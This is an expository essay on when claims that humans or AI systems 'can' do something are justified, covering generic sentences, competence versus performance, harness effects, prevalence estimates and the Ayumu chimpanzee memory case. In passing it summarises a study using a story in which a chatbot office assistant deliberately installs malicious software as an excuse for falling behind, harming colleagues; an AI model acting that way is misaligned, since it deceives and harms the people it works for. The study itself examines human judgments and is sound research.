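# When can we say that humans, or AI systems, are able to do something? Standards of evidence for capability claims

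## What it means to say that humans, or an AI system, can do something

A capability claim is a statement that a person, a group or a machine can do something, for example that humans can compose symphonies, that a chess program can beat a grandmaster, or that a chatbot can pass a bar exam. A capability, or ability, is what someone or something can do under suitable conditions, as distinct from what happened on one occasion. The claim that a candidate can pass bar exams therefore covers exams that haven't been written yet, as well as the one the candidate passed. Companies make these claims to sell AI systems, regulators rely on them when deciding what to restrict, and researchers argue over them, very often using humans as the standard of comparison.

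In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company that announces an AI and lets a visitor try it. The visitor asks it to multiply 317 by 913 (the answer is 289,421) and to memorise a phone number, and it fails at both. Its makers reply that the system is human-level and that most people would fail too, since many can't even work out 13 × 17. Yampolskiy tells the story to separate human-level AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to be a machine that can learn anything any other agent can learn. But the makers' reply also raises a simpler problem, because some people do multiply three-digit numbers in their heads. Whether "humans can do it" is true depends on which of at least six things the sentence means.

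### Six readings of "humans can"

| "Humans can" means | For 317 × 913, without paper | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person has done it | True: expert mental calculators do | One well-documented case |
| A stated share of people can | Depends on the share | Results from a sample of a named population |
| A typical adult can | False, if the makers are right | A sample in which more than half pass |
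| Nearly every healthy adult can | False, if the makers are right | A sample in which hardly anyone fails |
| Most people could after training | Plausible | A training study with ordinary people |
| People can together, with tools and institutions | True if paper and calculators count | The finished result |

If nearly every healthy adult can do something, then a typical adult can, and if a typical adult can, then someone can. These inferences do not hold in reverse. A prodigy's feat of mental arithmetic shows that someone can do it, but leaves open whether a typical adult could.

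The reading about training differs somewhat from the others, because it concerns what people could become able to do. In one laboratory, ordinary undergraduates practised multiplying large numbers without any external memory aid, and eventually reached the level of established experts. They learned to recall products they used to compute, and found more efficient methods and better ways of holding intermediate results in mind. So the experts' skill doesn't seem to require a rare kind of brain. It is less certain that most adults would reach that level, since students willing to practise for so long aren't representative of adults in general.

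The collective reading doesn't require any one person to have the whole ability. Only a tiny subset of people can do cutting-edge research in quantum physics, as Yampolskiy points out, and they need laboratories and colleagues to do it. By contrast, nearly everyone can speak and walk, so "humans can walk" is true even on the strong reading.

The makers' reply holds up if "human-level" means the level of a typical adult. It fails if the company has also advertised its machine as able to do whatever humans can do, including surgery and quantum physics, because no typical adult does those things and the company would be switching between two standards. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks or way of combining the results. That is a fair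 objection to the phrase on its own, but a much weaker one to a claim that more than half the adults of some country work out a given product correctly in five minutes without paper. Such a claim specifies the people, the task and the conditions, so anyone with a sample of those adults can check it.

### Why the sentence conceals its reading

"Humans can multiply three-digit numbers" is a generic sentence, which means it generalises about a kind without a word such as "all", "most" or "some" to specify how many members it covers. Generic sentences can be true despite exceptions. "Ravens are black" is true although some ravens are albino, and "ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females lay them. People accept "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" while knowing that very few mosquitoes do. They also accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", but only about one percent of ticks carry it, according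 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*. Yet people reject "humans are right-handed", which is true of over ninety percent of humans.

No cut-off in prevalence (the share of a population that has a property or, for an ability, would pass a given test) could sort those examples correctly. One proposal is that the content of the sentence matters, and that a few cases are enough when the property is dangerous or characteristic of the kind. Something like this may explain why "Humans can compose symphonies" sounds true. Hardly anyone can compose one, but composing music seems characteristically human.

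Accepting a generic on thin evidence can mislead hearers, who often take it as a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In experiments that Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman published in 2010, people who learned that 50, 30 or even 10 percent of an invented animal kind had a feature were often willing to accept the generic. People who were given only the generic and asked to estimate the prevalence often guessed 100 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that guesses can be more realistic for familiar animals.

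Later work complicates this picture. For *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, researchers asked 199 people about the standard examples in the theoretical literature. Everyone accepted "birds fly" and "dogs bark", but acceptance of generics about rare but dangerous traits ranged from 47 to 96 percent. One explanation discussed in the paper is that these sentences are false and people accept them by mistake, perhaps because they overestimate the danger. In *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?*, Hermans, Schaeken and colleagues (2026) report that researchers still disagree about what makes a generic seem justified to people.

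Much of this research is about the features of animals, so it may not apply to abilities. But it suggests a clear risk: a few gifted people are enough to make "humans can do this" sound right, while the hearer takes it to mean that nearly everyone can. An AI system is then expected to match a population that may not exist. An easy precaution is to report what particular people did, in the past tense. Participants in *Generics in science communication* judged scientific conclusions in the past tense to be less sweeping than generic ones, and also more credible. "Forty of the fifty students solved it" claims less than "humans can solve it" and is probably no less persuasive.

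### In general, and on one occasion

A claim about what one person can do may still be ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) compares two equally well-trained tennis players. One is at the service line with a racquet and ball, and the other is miles from a court and has neither. Both have the general ability to serve, but only the player on the court has the specific ability, meaning that nothing prevents her from serving now. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, make the same distinction in baseball, where "Jian can hit a homerun" is a different claim from saying that he can hit one on the next pitch.

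Claims about what an AI system can do are usually about general abilities. A chatbot doesn't lose its ability to translate French when its servers go down. According to *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on testing artificial systems for awareness, this affects how tests should be designed. A narrow system with one job may need testing only on that job, whereas a system that works across many settings needs evidence about the abilities behind its successes, because those abilities affect how it will behave when conditions change.

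General abilities also differ in range. A player who can serve only in still air, on a good court and with no distractions still has a general ability, but a fragile one. In a weak sense of "able", people can do whatever they have done, so someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. The stronger sense requires some control over the result. If "humans can do this" means that one person has done it, the claim is therefore only as strong as the evidence that this person's success wasn't luck. A correct six-digit product is hardly ever luck, since there are 900,000 six-digit numbers to guess from, whereas someone who picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time.

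The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for agents, and many philosophers don't count present AI systems as agents. Harding and Sharadin don't try to settle whether they are. They note that people already talk about what enzymes can digest and how much moisture warm air can hold, and that an account of what models can do doesn't require models to be agents either.

### Performance and competence

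A person or system can have a general ability and still perform poorly when observed. Cognitive scientists call the ability "competence" and the observed behaviour "performance", a distinction that Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, traces to the linguist Noam Chomsky. Native English speakers who know the past tense of "swim" sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" because of a lapse in attention or memory. Infants know something about gravity, although they clumsily drop their toys. When psychologists show them a puppet show in which an object floats without support, they stare at it for longer than at one that rests on a surface.

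Some failures do suggest a lack of competence. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among humans and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. Because he still failed with the obvious obstacle removed, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

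Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, redefine performance and competence so that the terms apply to machines without assuming that machines know things. Performance is how closely behaviour matches the standard of success for a task. Competence is the underlying capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Performance can be good without competence, as when a student cheats, or bad despite competence, as when a student panics. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers allow for both possibilities when they test people, but with language models they nearly always look for the first and seldom for the second. They suspect that this comes from a well-meant wish not to see human qualities in a machine without evidence.

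The definition is vague about which conditions count as "ideal". When testing whether someone can multiply 317 by 913, it seems fair to give them quiet and enough time. Allowing a pencil is debatable. With a calculator, almost any adult would pass, but the calculator would be doing the multiplication. How much the conditions can improve before the credit belongs to something else depends on what we count as part of the person or system being tested, which is usually obvious for a person.

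### What counts as the AI system

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers (its parameters) are set by training on text. It takes in a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a score to every token that could come next. This function can't hold a conversation by itself. Other software has to cut the user's text into tokens, turn the scores into probabilities, pick a token and repeat the process. A commercial chatbot also has instructions that the user never sees, filters on what goes in and comes out, and sometimes a search engine or a program that runs code.

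In a test, the prompt is the text that the model receives. Many prompts can pose the same task. For example, "What is 317 × 913?" is one prompt for the task of multiplying 317 by 913. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. One benchmark might consist of a thousand pairs of three-digit numbers, scored by the percentage of correct products. The human baseline is the result that people get on the same test. The harness is the software around the model during a test, including its instructions, memory, tools and limits.

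Harding and Sharadin compare testing a language model with testing a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Anyone who tests Kevin has to decide on the lighting, how long he gets with each vase and whether he may touch the glaze. They don't have to decide what counts as part of Kevin, but evaluators of a language model do have to decide what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin propose that whatever evaluators hold fixed across all evaluations of a model may count as part of it, and that everything that varies from test to test belongs to the conditions. By this rule they count only the network. They exclude even the software that cuts text into tokens, although the network was trained with one particular version of it, because some evaluators have swapped it and got better scores on a set of abstract puzzles. If the software around a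 model becomes very elaborate and chains many calls together, they would speak of a new model.

Suppose Yampolskiy's company had shipped its system with a calculator that is always on. If nobody ever tests the system without the calculator, the calculator is part of the system, and the system can multiply. If a researcher then gets access to the network and runs it with and without the calculator, the calculator becomes a condition of the test, and whether the network can multiply is an open question again, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. The rule is therefore a convention for keeping comparisons consistent, and Harding and Sharadin say they regard the choice as largely conventional. The choice also depends on what testers can vary. Outsiders who test a commercial product can't change its hidden instructions, so in practice their results are about the product.

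A capability claim about AI can thus be about the trained network alone, the network in a particular harness, or a product as customers use it. Philosophers' distinction between narrow and wide abilities in people applies well here. A narrow ability depends only on a person's internal constitution, while a wide one also depends on their surroundings. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on AI for offensive hacking, warns that one score for a model and its harness together doesn't measure the model. For the small model in that paper, the harness accounted for nearly all of the recall, the share of targets found. Anyone who uses such a score to restrict, buy or certify something has to say which component is responsible for the result.

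Harding and Sharadin observe that a model might be unable to create malware even though inexperienced programmers can create malware with it. For someone worried about malware, the claim about the programmers is the one to test.

The last claim, "AI can do this", is another generic, this time about AI systems as a class. Often the evidence is that a single system did the thing in a single harness, so the claim corresponds to "at least one person has done it". "AI can't do this" is a far stronger claim, because it covers every system in every harness, including combinations that nobody has tried. AI systems do differ from humans in that an exact copy of a trained network has all the original's abilities, whereas a mental calculator can't transfer her skill to a neighbour. Yampolskiy imagines a single agent that combines the abilities of all existing AI systems. He expects it to outperform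 any one person on average, though perhaps not humanity taken as a single agent. But nobody can credit that agent with any ability until it exists. If one system writes poetry and another plays Go, it doesn't follow that any single system can do both, just as it wouldn't for two people.

### Two errors and three claims

Judgments about capability can be wrong in two ways. A false positive credits a capability that is absent, as when a student passes a test by cheating. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. A false negative denies a capability that is present, as when nerves cause a student to fail. The equivalent for a model is an auxiliary factor, something outside the competence being tested that can still cause failure, such as an unfamiliar answer format. Evaluators try to remove these obstacles through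 elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance by using better prompts, examples, tools, computing time or further training.

We can't tell from a score alone which error, if any, it is leading us to make. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that people present benchmark results as measurements of capability when they are inferences, and that every such inference assumes some theory of what it means to be capable at the task. Harding and Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The inference also depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named after. If all of Kevin's vases came from the Yuan dynasty, we could apply his score to Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike.

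How serious each error is depends on what the ability is used for. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the same classification ability has different implications in health care than in entertainment recommendations.

People also reach opposite conclusions because they are judging different claims. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between claims that a capability is completely absent from a model, partially present, and robustly present. One way to make these claims precise is to state which inputs they cover. We can write *f*|<sub>*A*</sub> ≈ *g* to mean that the model *f* behaves approximately like the function *g* on the set of inputs *A*. For example, if *g* is multiplication, a model might match *g* on all pairs of one-digit numbers, most two-digit pairs and almost no three-digit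 pairs. Someone who says the model can multiply and someone who says it can't would each be describing part of these results, and they could resolve their disagreement by specifying *A*.

In real cases, the boundary of *A* may not fall where a person would expect. Few people who can count to 100 do worse when the correct answer is 83, but GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, counted markedly worse when the answer was a number like 83, which is less likely to appear in text, than when it was a number like 100.

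Another definition places the capability in the network's internal computations, so that a model can add if some circuit inside it performs addition, even if that circuit is seldom or never used. The two definitions can disagree about a model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests. The model lacks the capability if we judge by its answers over the relevant inputs, but it may still have a circuit for it, which further training could bring out. This is a problem for anyone who wants to certify that a dangerous capability is completely absent, and *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* warns that prompting and further training can reveal a capability but can't rigorously establish that there is none. No definition has general agreement yet.

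Much of the argument relies on examples. Someone reports that a model can reason about other people's beliefs, someone else finds questions on which it fails, and each thinks the other has been refuted. The first result counts against complete absence, unless it came from luck or leaked answers. The second counts against robust presence, unless something incidental caused the failure. If both are correct, the capability is partially present, and it is useful to find out on which questions the model shows it.

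## From some individuals to a whole population

If one person multiplies 317 by 913 without paper, in front of witnesses, that proves some people can do it, even if a thousand others later fail. But to show that most people can, we have to test people who weren't chosen for their talent. Even then, some of them may pass by luck, and the group we test may differ from the population the claim is about.

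### Estimating prevalence from a sample

Suppose a museum shows visitors twenty vases, one genuine Ming and nineteen forgeries, and asks each visitor to pick the genuine one. Visitors who can't tell the difference will still pick it one time in twenty. *Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) shows how to correct for such lucky passes. The paper is for psychologists and neuroscientists who test participants for an effect and want to know how common it is, but the same arithmetic applies to abilities.

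Let *a* be the false-positive rate, the chance that someone without the ability passes anyway. Here it is 0.05. Let *g* be the prevalence, the share of the population who would pass because they have the ability. A visitor picked at random has the ability with probability *g*, and then she passes. With probability 1 − *g* she lacks it, and then she passes with probability *a*. Her overall chance of passing is therefore

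(1 − *g*) × *a* + *g*

If *k* out of *n* visitors pass, the best guess at this chance is the observed pass rate, *k*/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *g* gives the best estimate of the prevalence:

*g* = (*k*/*n* − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

If eight visitors in ten pass, the estimate is (0.80 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 79%. The correction is small because most of those who pass have the ability. It is much larger, relative to the observed rate, when few people pass. With one pass in ten, the estimate is about 5%, half the observed rate, and even that may be too high. If nobody had the ability, the chance of at least one lucky pass among ten visitors would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. So a single pass in a group of ten is weak evidence that anyone can do it.

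A second test fixes most of this. If visitors must pass again with twenty new vases, a guesser's chance falls to 0.05 × 0.05, or one in 400, and the chance that any of ten guessers passes both tests falls to about 2.5%. Retests are even more important in a search for prodigies. Among a thousand visitors with no eye for porcelain, about fifty would pass the first test, two or three would also pass the second, and most likely none would pass a third. But retests only protect against luck, so a visitor who got the answers from a friend at the museum could still pass all three.

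The formula gives only a best guess, which could be far off with just ten visitors. One way to show the uncertainty is to find how low the prevalence could be before the result became surprising. If all ten visitors pass, the best estimate is 100%. But if only 74% of the population would pass the test, ten random visitors would still all pass about one time in twenty, since 0.74<sup>10</sup> is roughly 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten out of ten therefore supports a pass rate above about 74%. Some of those passes could be lucky, so the limit for the prevalence is slightly lower, about 73%. The same calculation gives the other limits in this table.

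| Visitors who passed | Best estimate of prevalence | Lower limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 of 10 | 5% | 0% |
| 8 of 10 | 79% | 47% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 73% |
| 80 of 100 | 79% | 71% |

Eight passes in ten fall just short of supporting "most people can", because the lower confidence limit on the pass rate is under 50%. Eighty in a hundred give the same best estimate and easily support the claim. The stronger claim that nearly everyone can requires testing many more people. If "nearly everyone" means that at least 95% would pass, the sample must include at least 59 people, even if none of them fail. For 99%, it must include about 300.

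Ince and colleagues express the uncertainty in a different way. They begin by treating every prevalence as equally plausible and then calculate how plausible each one is in light of the results, which gives a range as well as a best estimate. For 24 passes in 30, the estimate is 79% and the range is 61% to 91%. There is a 96% probability that the true value lies in that range, given their starting assumption. (They chose 96% over the customary 95% as a reminder that the number is arbitrary.)

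Small studies can still be informative if the test is strict enough. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* (Ince, Kay and Schyns, 2022) points out that the bottom of this range is about 25% whether 4 people out of 5 pass, 6 out of 10, 10 out of 20 or 22 out of 50. A researcher who finds an effect in four people out of five can't say that most people have it, but can say that it is probably not rare. Scientists often dismiss such results as case studies that apply only to the people tested.

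All these figures describe who would pass this particular test, and some people with the ability will fail it. If only a proportion *b* of people with the ability pass, the chance of a pass becomes (1 − *g*) × *a* + *g* × *b*. Suppose that nerves or bad light cause one expert in five to choose the wrong vase, so that *b* is 0.8. Then eight passes in ten is what we would expect if every visitor were an expert. Researchers seldom know *b*, and it may vary from person to person, so Ince and colleagues set it to 1. Their estimate is therefore cautious, because the share of people with the ability may be higher than the share who would show it on the test.

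### Averages and individuals

Many studies report an average, such as the mean score of a group, instead of counting how many people passed. An average can be badly misleading about how many people can do something. If the mean score of a class on a test is 50%, every student may have solved half the problems, or half the students may have solved all of them and the rest none.

Ince and colleagues demonstrate this with simulated experiments. In one, each of fifty people has a personal effect drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, so some effects are positive, others are negative and the population average is zero. (Coffee might work this way if it made some people faster at a task and others slower.) The simulation generates 500 noisy measurements for each person. A standard test correctly shows no average effect, but when the researchers test each person separately, 32 show a clear effect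 in one direction or the other. The estimated prevalence is 62%, with a range of 47% to 76%.

Nearly everyone in that simulation has some effect, because a number drawn from a bell curve is practically never exactly zero. The 62% are those whose effect is large enough to detect in 500 measurements. In a similar simulation with only 20 measurements per person, 11 of 50 people show an effect, although the population average is now above zero. The formula then gives a prevalence of about 18%. These estimates depend more on how thoroughly researchers test each person than on how many people they test, so a low estimate may only mean that they took few measurements per person.

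Another simulation compares two groups of twenty with similar averages. In the first, everyone comes from a population with a moderate effect. In the second, a quarter of the population has a very large effect and the rest have practically none. The usual comparison of averages finds no significant difference between the groups, but the estimated prevalence is 61 percentage points higher in the first. Humans and chimpanzees could therefore have similar average scores on a task even if nearly all the humans could do it and only a few of the chimpanzees could.

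The method can't be applied to data from a single participant, as Ince and colleagues acknowledge in the later article. It also requires enough data from each person to tell skill from luck. That may be impossible to get when a task works only once, such as a riddle, which someone who has seen the solution can't attempt afresh. Because the method analyses each person separately, it may also miss weak effects that would show up in pooled data.

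### Whom the sample represents

The formula also assumes that the participants are a random sample of the population in the claim, which is often false. Suppose that 90% of university students could pass some test but only 40% of other adults could, and that one adult in ten is a student. Then 45% of adults could pass. A researcher who tests a thousand students will find that about 900 pass, giving a very precise estimate that is twice the true figure. Testing another thousand students would make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

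In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan showed how heavily psychologists had relied on participants they called WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. About 96% of the participants in leading psychology journals came from countries with 12% of the world's population. The researchers reviewed studies comparing societies and found large differences even in seemingly basic abilities, with WEIRD participants often at one extreme. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American students were among the people most strongly fooled, while some foragers in the Kalahari were hardly fooled at all. A claim about what humans see or can do may therefore be wrong about most humans if it rests on tests of American students.

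Research on animals has a similar problem. A chimpanzee's history can affect its performance on a test as much as schooling affects a person's. Farrar, Voudouris and Clayton argued in 2021 that studies of animal cognition often use small and idiosyncratic samples, so it's hard to know whether a result holds for a species or only for the animals in one laboratory.

The share of chimpanzees that learn to crack nuts ranges from none to all, depending on the group studied. A chimpanzee cracks a nut by putting it on a hard surface and hitting it with a stone or a piece of wood. It is very unlikely to succeed by luck, so the share that learn is a direct estimate of how common the ability is. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) brings together results from several groups. At Bossou in Guinea, about a quarter of the chimpanzees never learn, despite watching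 others do it day after day. In two experiments elsewhere, 21 of 28 (75%) learned. In a zoo, none of 13 did. In the Taï forest in Côte d'Ivoire, all the chimpanzees learn.

One possible explanation for the differences is that the skill requires a certain level of physical and mental development, as the researchers at the zoo thought, but Read and colleagues reply that the zoo's chimpanzees were older adults, already past the age at which they could have learned it. Another is that the anvils at Taï are tree roots, which stay in place. Read and colleagues think this makes the task easier because a chimpanzee has to keep only the nut and the hammer in mind. Whichever explanation is right, "chimpanzees can crack nuts" is true in the sense that some do, but any percentage describes particular chimpanzees using particular anvils, not the whole species.

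The same review describes a puzzle in which a peanut lies in a narrow, fixed tube and can be reached by adding water until it floats to the top. When the peanut was already floating on some water, five of 21 chimpanzees solved the puzzle by spitting mouthfuls of water into the tube. None of 23 solved it when the tube began dry. Children could pour water from a pitcher. With some water already in the tube, 17% of four-year-olds and 75% of eight-year-olds succeeded, but when it began dry, none of the four-year-olds and 42% of the eight-year-olds did. Humans would therefore seem about as good as chimpanzees at the puzzle if only four-year-olds were tested, but far better if only eight-year-olds were.

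### The chimpanzee Ayumu

One of the best-known comparisons between humans and another species rested largely on one chimpanzee, Ayumu. He was born in 2000 at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute, where his mother, Ai, had already learned to use Arabic numerals, and he learned the order of the numerals from 1 to 9. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa published an experiment in which several numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared at random places on a touchscreen. After a fraction of a second, white squares covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in ascending order of the numerals underneath.

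Ayumu was correct about 79% of the time when five numerals were shown for 210 milliseconds, about as long as the eye needs to move from one place to another. This can't have been luck, since five squares can be touched in 120 different orders. Roberts and Quillinan report in *The Chimp Challenge* that the nine university students and Ai all scored between 20% and 40% at that speed.

Matsuzawa drew a conclusion about young chimpanzees in general. Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* quotes him calling their working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) for numerals "extraordinary" and better than that of adult humans who took the same test. In *Primate Memory* (2021), Matsuzawa adds that all three of the young chimpanzees he tested did much better than the students. But these three were far from a random sample, since they had grown up in the same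 institute and had worked with numerals on touchscreens from an early age. Even in a random sample, three successes out of three would support only the claim that more than about 37% of young chimpanzees can do as well.

The original experiment also couldn't separate the effect of species from the effect of practice. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, objected that Ayumu had practised for many sessions before the researchers measured his final performance, while the students had not practised at all. When Silberberg and Kearns let two people practise, both became as accurate as Ayumu. A year later, Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two university students, who reached 93% and 97%, as Terhune, Rothen and Cohen Kadosh (2013) report in *Correcting misconceptions about synaesthesia*.

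These replies refute the claim that no human can match Ayumu at five numerals, though one person's success would have been enough to do that. They don't show that most humans could match him. Four successes out of four support a pass rate above about 47%, and only if those four people were typical of humanity, which nobody established. The evidence that ordinary people can do this after training is better than the evidence that ordinary chimpanzees can, but it also comes from only a few individuals.

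Roberts and Quillinan searched more widely by turning the task into an online game, which about 170 people played. Players who had completed more trials did better. The researchers then selected the 66 players who got more than 75% of their five-numeral trials right across all display times. These players' average at 210 milliseconds was within 5% of Ayumu's. This is further evidence that some humans can do the task, but it's less impressive than it sounds. Selecting players for high scores raises their average, and some of them will have been lucky, since half of all players completed 24 trials or fewer. The online version was also easier because it always used consecutive numerals starting from 1.

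Ayumu still seems to be ahead when there are more numerals. Roberts and Quillinan cite a report of about 80% accuracy with eight numerals at the same speed. With nine, their best player scored 18% over 174 trials, and all players combined got 75 of 2,347 attempts right. Matsuzawa maintains that no human has ever matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals, even after extensive practice. That may be true of everyone tested so far, but a single well-trained person could disprove it. Read and colleagues also doubt that the task measures working memory at all, because Ayumu might have relied on something more like a brief visual after-image.

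The claim spread much faster than the corrections. Cook and Wilson complained in a letter to *Science* in 2010 that popular and scientific media had repeated it uncritically. In 2012 the writer Jason Collins published a blog post called "Chimps 1, Humans 0". He corrected it only in 2024, in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, where he explains that he hadn't known about the criticism. Researchers also built theories on the result. Matsuzawa proposed that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees may have had an extraordinary memory, which humans lost as they acquired language. Nicholas Humphrey suggested that Ayumu saw numerals in colour. Terhune and colleagues reply that the evidence doesn't support this, and that Ayumu's performance needs no extraordinary explanation because trained humans have surpassed it.

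Later work at the same institute suggests that it is risky to let one animal represent the others. Muramatsu and Matsuzawa (2023), in *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, taught six chimpanzees, including Ayumu, the order of the numerals up to 19. This time it was another young chimpanzee, Pal, who mastered the order of the two-digit numerals with 100% accuracy. If the researchers had worked only with Pal, they might have credited chimpanzees with a different special talent. The human comparison group, six students and staff members, was again untrained. That was reasonable here, because the researchers said they wanted to know how untrained people handle two-digit numerals.

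A sound comparison between the species would need a sample from each, given the same practice and test. Ince and colleagues (2021) provide a way to analyse such data. In their simulated example, 45 of 60 members of one group pass and 11 of 40 members of another. The estimated difference in prevalence is 49 percentage points, with a range of 29 to 67. Nobody has results like these for the numeral task. The next section discusses the similar problem of how to choose the humans to compare an AI system with.

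### From one model to AI systems in general

Statements about what AI can do also generalise from a few cases to a class. Researchers can list the members of a human population and pick some at random, but there is no such list of AI models, and it's unclear what should be on one. It could include every network anyone has ever trained, or only the ones on sale. It's also unclear whether a slightly modified copy counts as another model, and whether a chatbot with millions of users should count for more than one with ten. Each choice would give a different prevalence, so readers would learn very little from "30% of AI models can do this" without knowing how the models were counted.

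Researchers usually test the best-known or most capable models. That is a sensible way to find out what the best systems can do, but a poor way to estimate how common an ability is among all models, just as testing grandmasters would be a poor way to find out how well adults in general play chess.

Models are also less independent than people are. Suppose a reviewer tests ten chatbots and eight pass. The formula gives 79%, as it did for the museum's visitors. But if all eight run on the same network, and the other two each run on a different one, the reviewer has tested only three networks, and one passed. Testing ten identical copies is even less informative about models in general. It is like testing one person ten times, which measures how reliable that person is (a question for a later section) but not how other people would do.

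The arithmetic does work for some narrower populations. Ince and colleagues write that their method applies directly to people, rodents and deep neural networks, the kind of network on which current AI is based. A developer could train the same design many times from different random starting points and test every network. If eight of ten passed, the estimate of 79% would apply to networks produced by this design and training, but not to AI as a whole.

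The question about AI is usually whether any model has an ability, not how common the ability is. "No AI model can do this" is a claim about every model, so one verified success refutes it, just as one trained student refuted the claim that no human could keep up with Ayumu. A string of failures can't establish the claim, and even a survey of every existing model would be out of date once someone trained a new one.

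Because networks can be copied, a single success also has larger practical consequences for AI than for people. If one person in a million has an ability, it remains rare, but once one model has it, the owner can run as many copies as the hardware allows. If the owner publishes the network, anyone with suitable hardware can run it too, although a success that depended on a particular harness may not carry over. So nearly everyone who wants to use an ability may be able to, even if almost no models have it. Someone worried about misuse should therefore care whether any accessible model has a dangerous ability, how much that model costs to run and who can get hold of it, much more than what share of models have the ability. A hospital choosing between five products, on the other hand, has to test those five, because another model's ability to read an X-ray doesn't show that they can.

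Some evidence, mainly from judgments about morality, suggests that people generalise too readily from one AI system to the rest. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), 720 Americans read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, which harmed colleagues, and in the other it downloaded ordinary software by the normal procedure. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely assistants of that kind in general were to act immorally. The average rating for chatbot assistants was 3.93 after reading about the bad chatbot and 2.74 after the harmless one. For human assistants the averages were 3.49 and 2.67. The difference between these two increases wasn't statistically significant, so at this stage people seemed to generalise about chatbots and human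 assistants in much the same way.

In a second experiment, with 684 participants, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the questions were about "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". One bad AI raised the rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61, but one bad human barely changed the rating of humans (4.15 compared with 4.05). Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as much alike and humans as varied, but they didn't test this explanation. It also isn't clear which of the changes between the two experiments caused the results to differ. Both experiments used invented stories, so they don't show how people react to a system they have used themselves.

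An AI that sabotages its office has behaved badly, which is different from lacking an ability. Earlier experiments by Longoni and colleagues, which Manoli and colleagues summarise, are closer to capability. In 13 experiments, more than 3,000 participants read about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes. They generalised from one AI's failure to other AIs more than from one human's failure to other humans. If people do the same in everyday life, someone who catches one chatbot in a mistake may conclude that AI can't do the task, which is the inference that a single failure supports least. Neither set of experiments shows whether people generalise as readily from a success.

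Generalising from one AI product to another is sometimes reasonable. Two products that run on the same network are likely to share many of its weaknesses, so a failure in one is a good reason to check the other. The failure is weaker evidence about a network that another company trained on different data, and users usually can't tell from a product's name which case applies.

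## Which humans set the human standard

A company that calls its AI system "human-level" on a test is comparing the system's score with a human baseline. The researchers who produce that baseline choose whom to recruit, what to pay them, how much time to give them, and how to combine their answers into a single number. Any of these choices can move the baseline by ten percentage points or more, so the same AI score can be above one human baseline and below another.

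### How researchers build a baseline

Many studies use whoever is easiest to recruit. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, mention graduate students, collaborators and crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online). Even within one paper, "human" can mean quite different groups. *VISTA* (2026) tests an AI system on several sets of visual games and puzzles. The human scores come from members of the public for one set, from 106 people recruited online for another, and from 16 adults with university degrees for a third. *AwarenessBench* (2026) reports separate averages for 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers. Twelve people are too few to tell us much about engineers in general, but the test already asked a lot of each participant. The researchers kept only 153 of the benchmark's 14,381 questions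 for humans, and even those could take up to five hours.

Pay and time matter because people can fail at things they are able to do if they don't care or have to rush. Elicitation is therefore a problem for people as well as for models. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 people online and screened out those who failed attention checks. The remaining answers still varied widely, and the researchers thought this often reflected effort more than ability.

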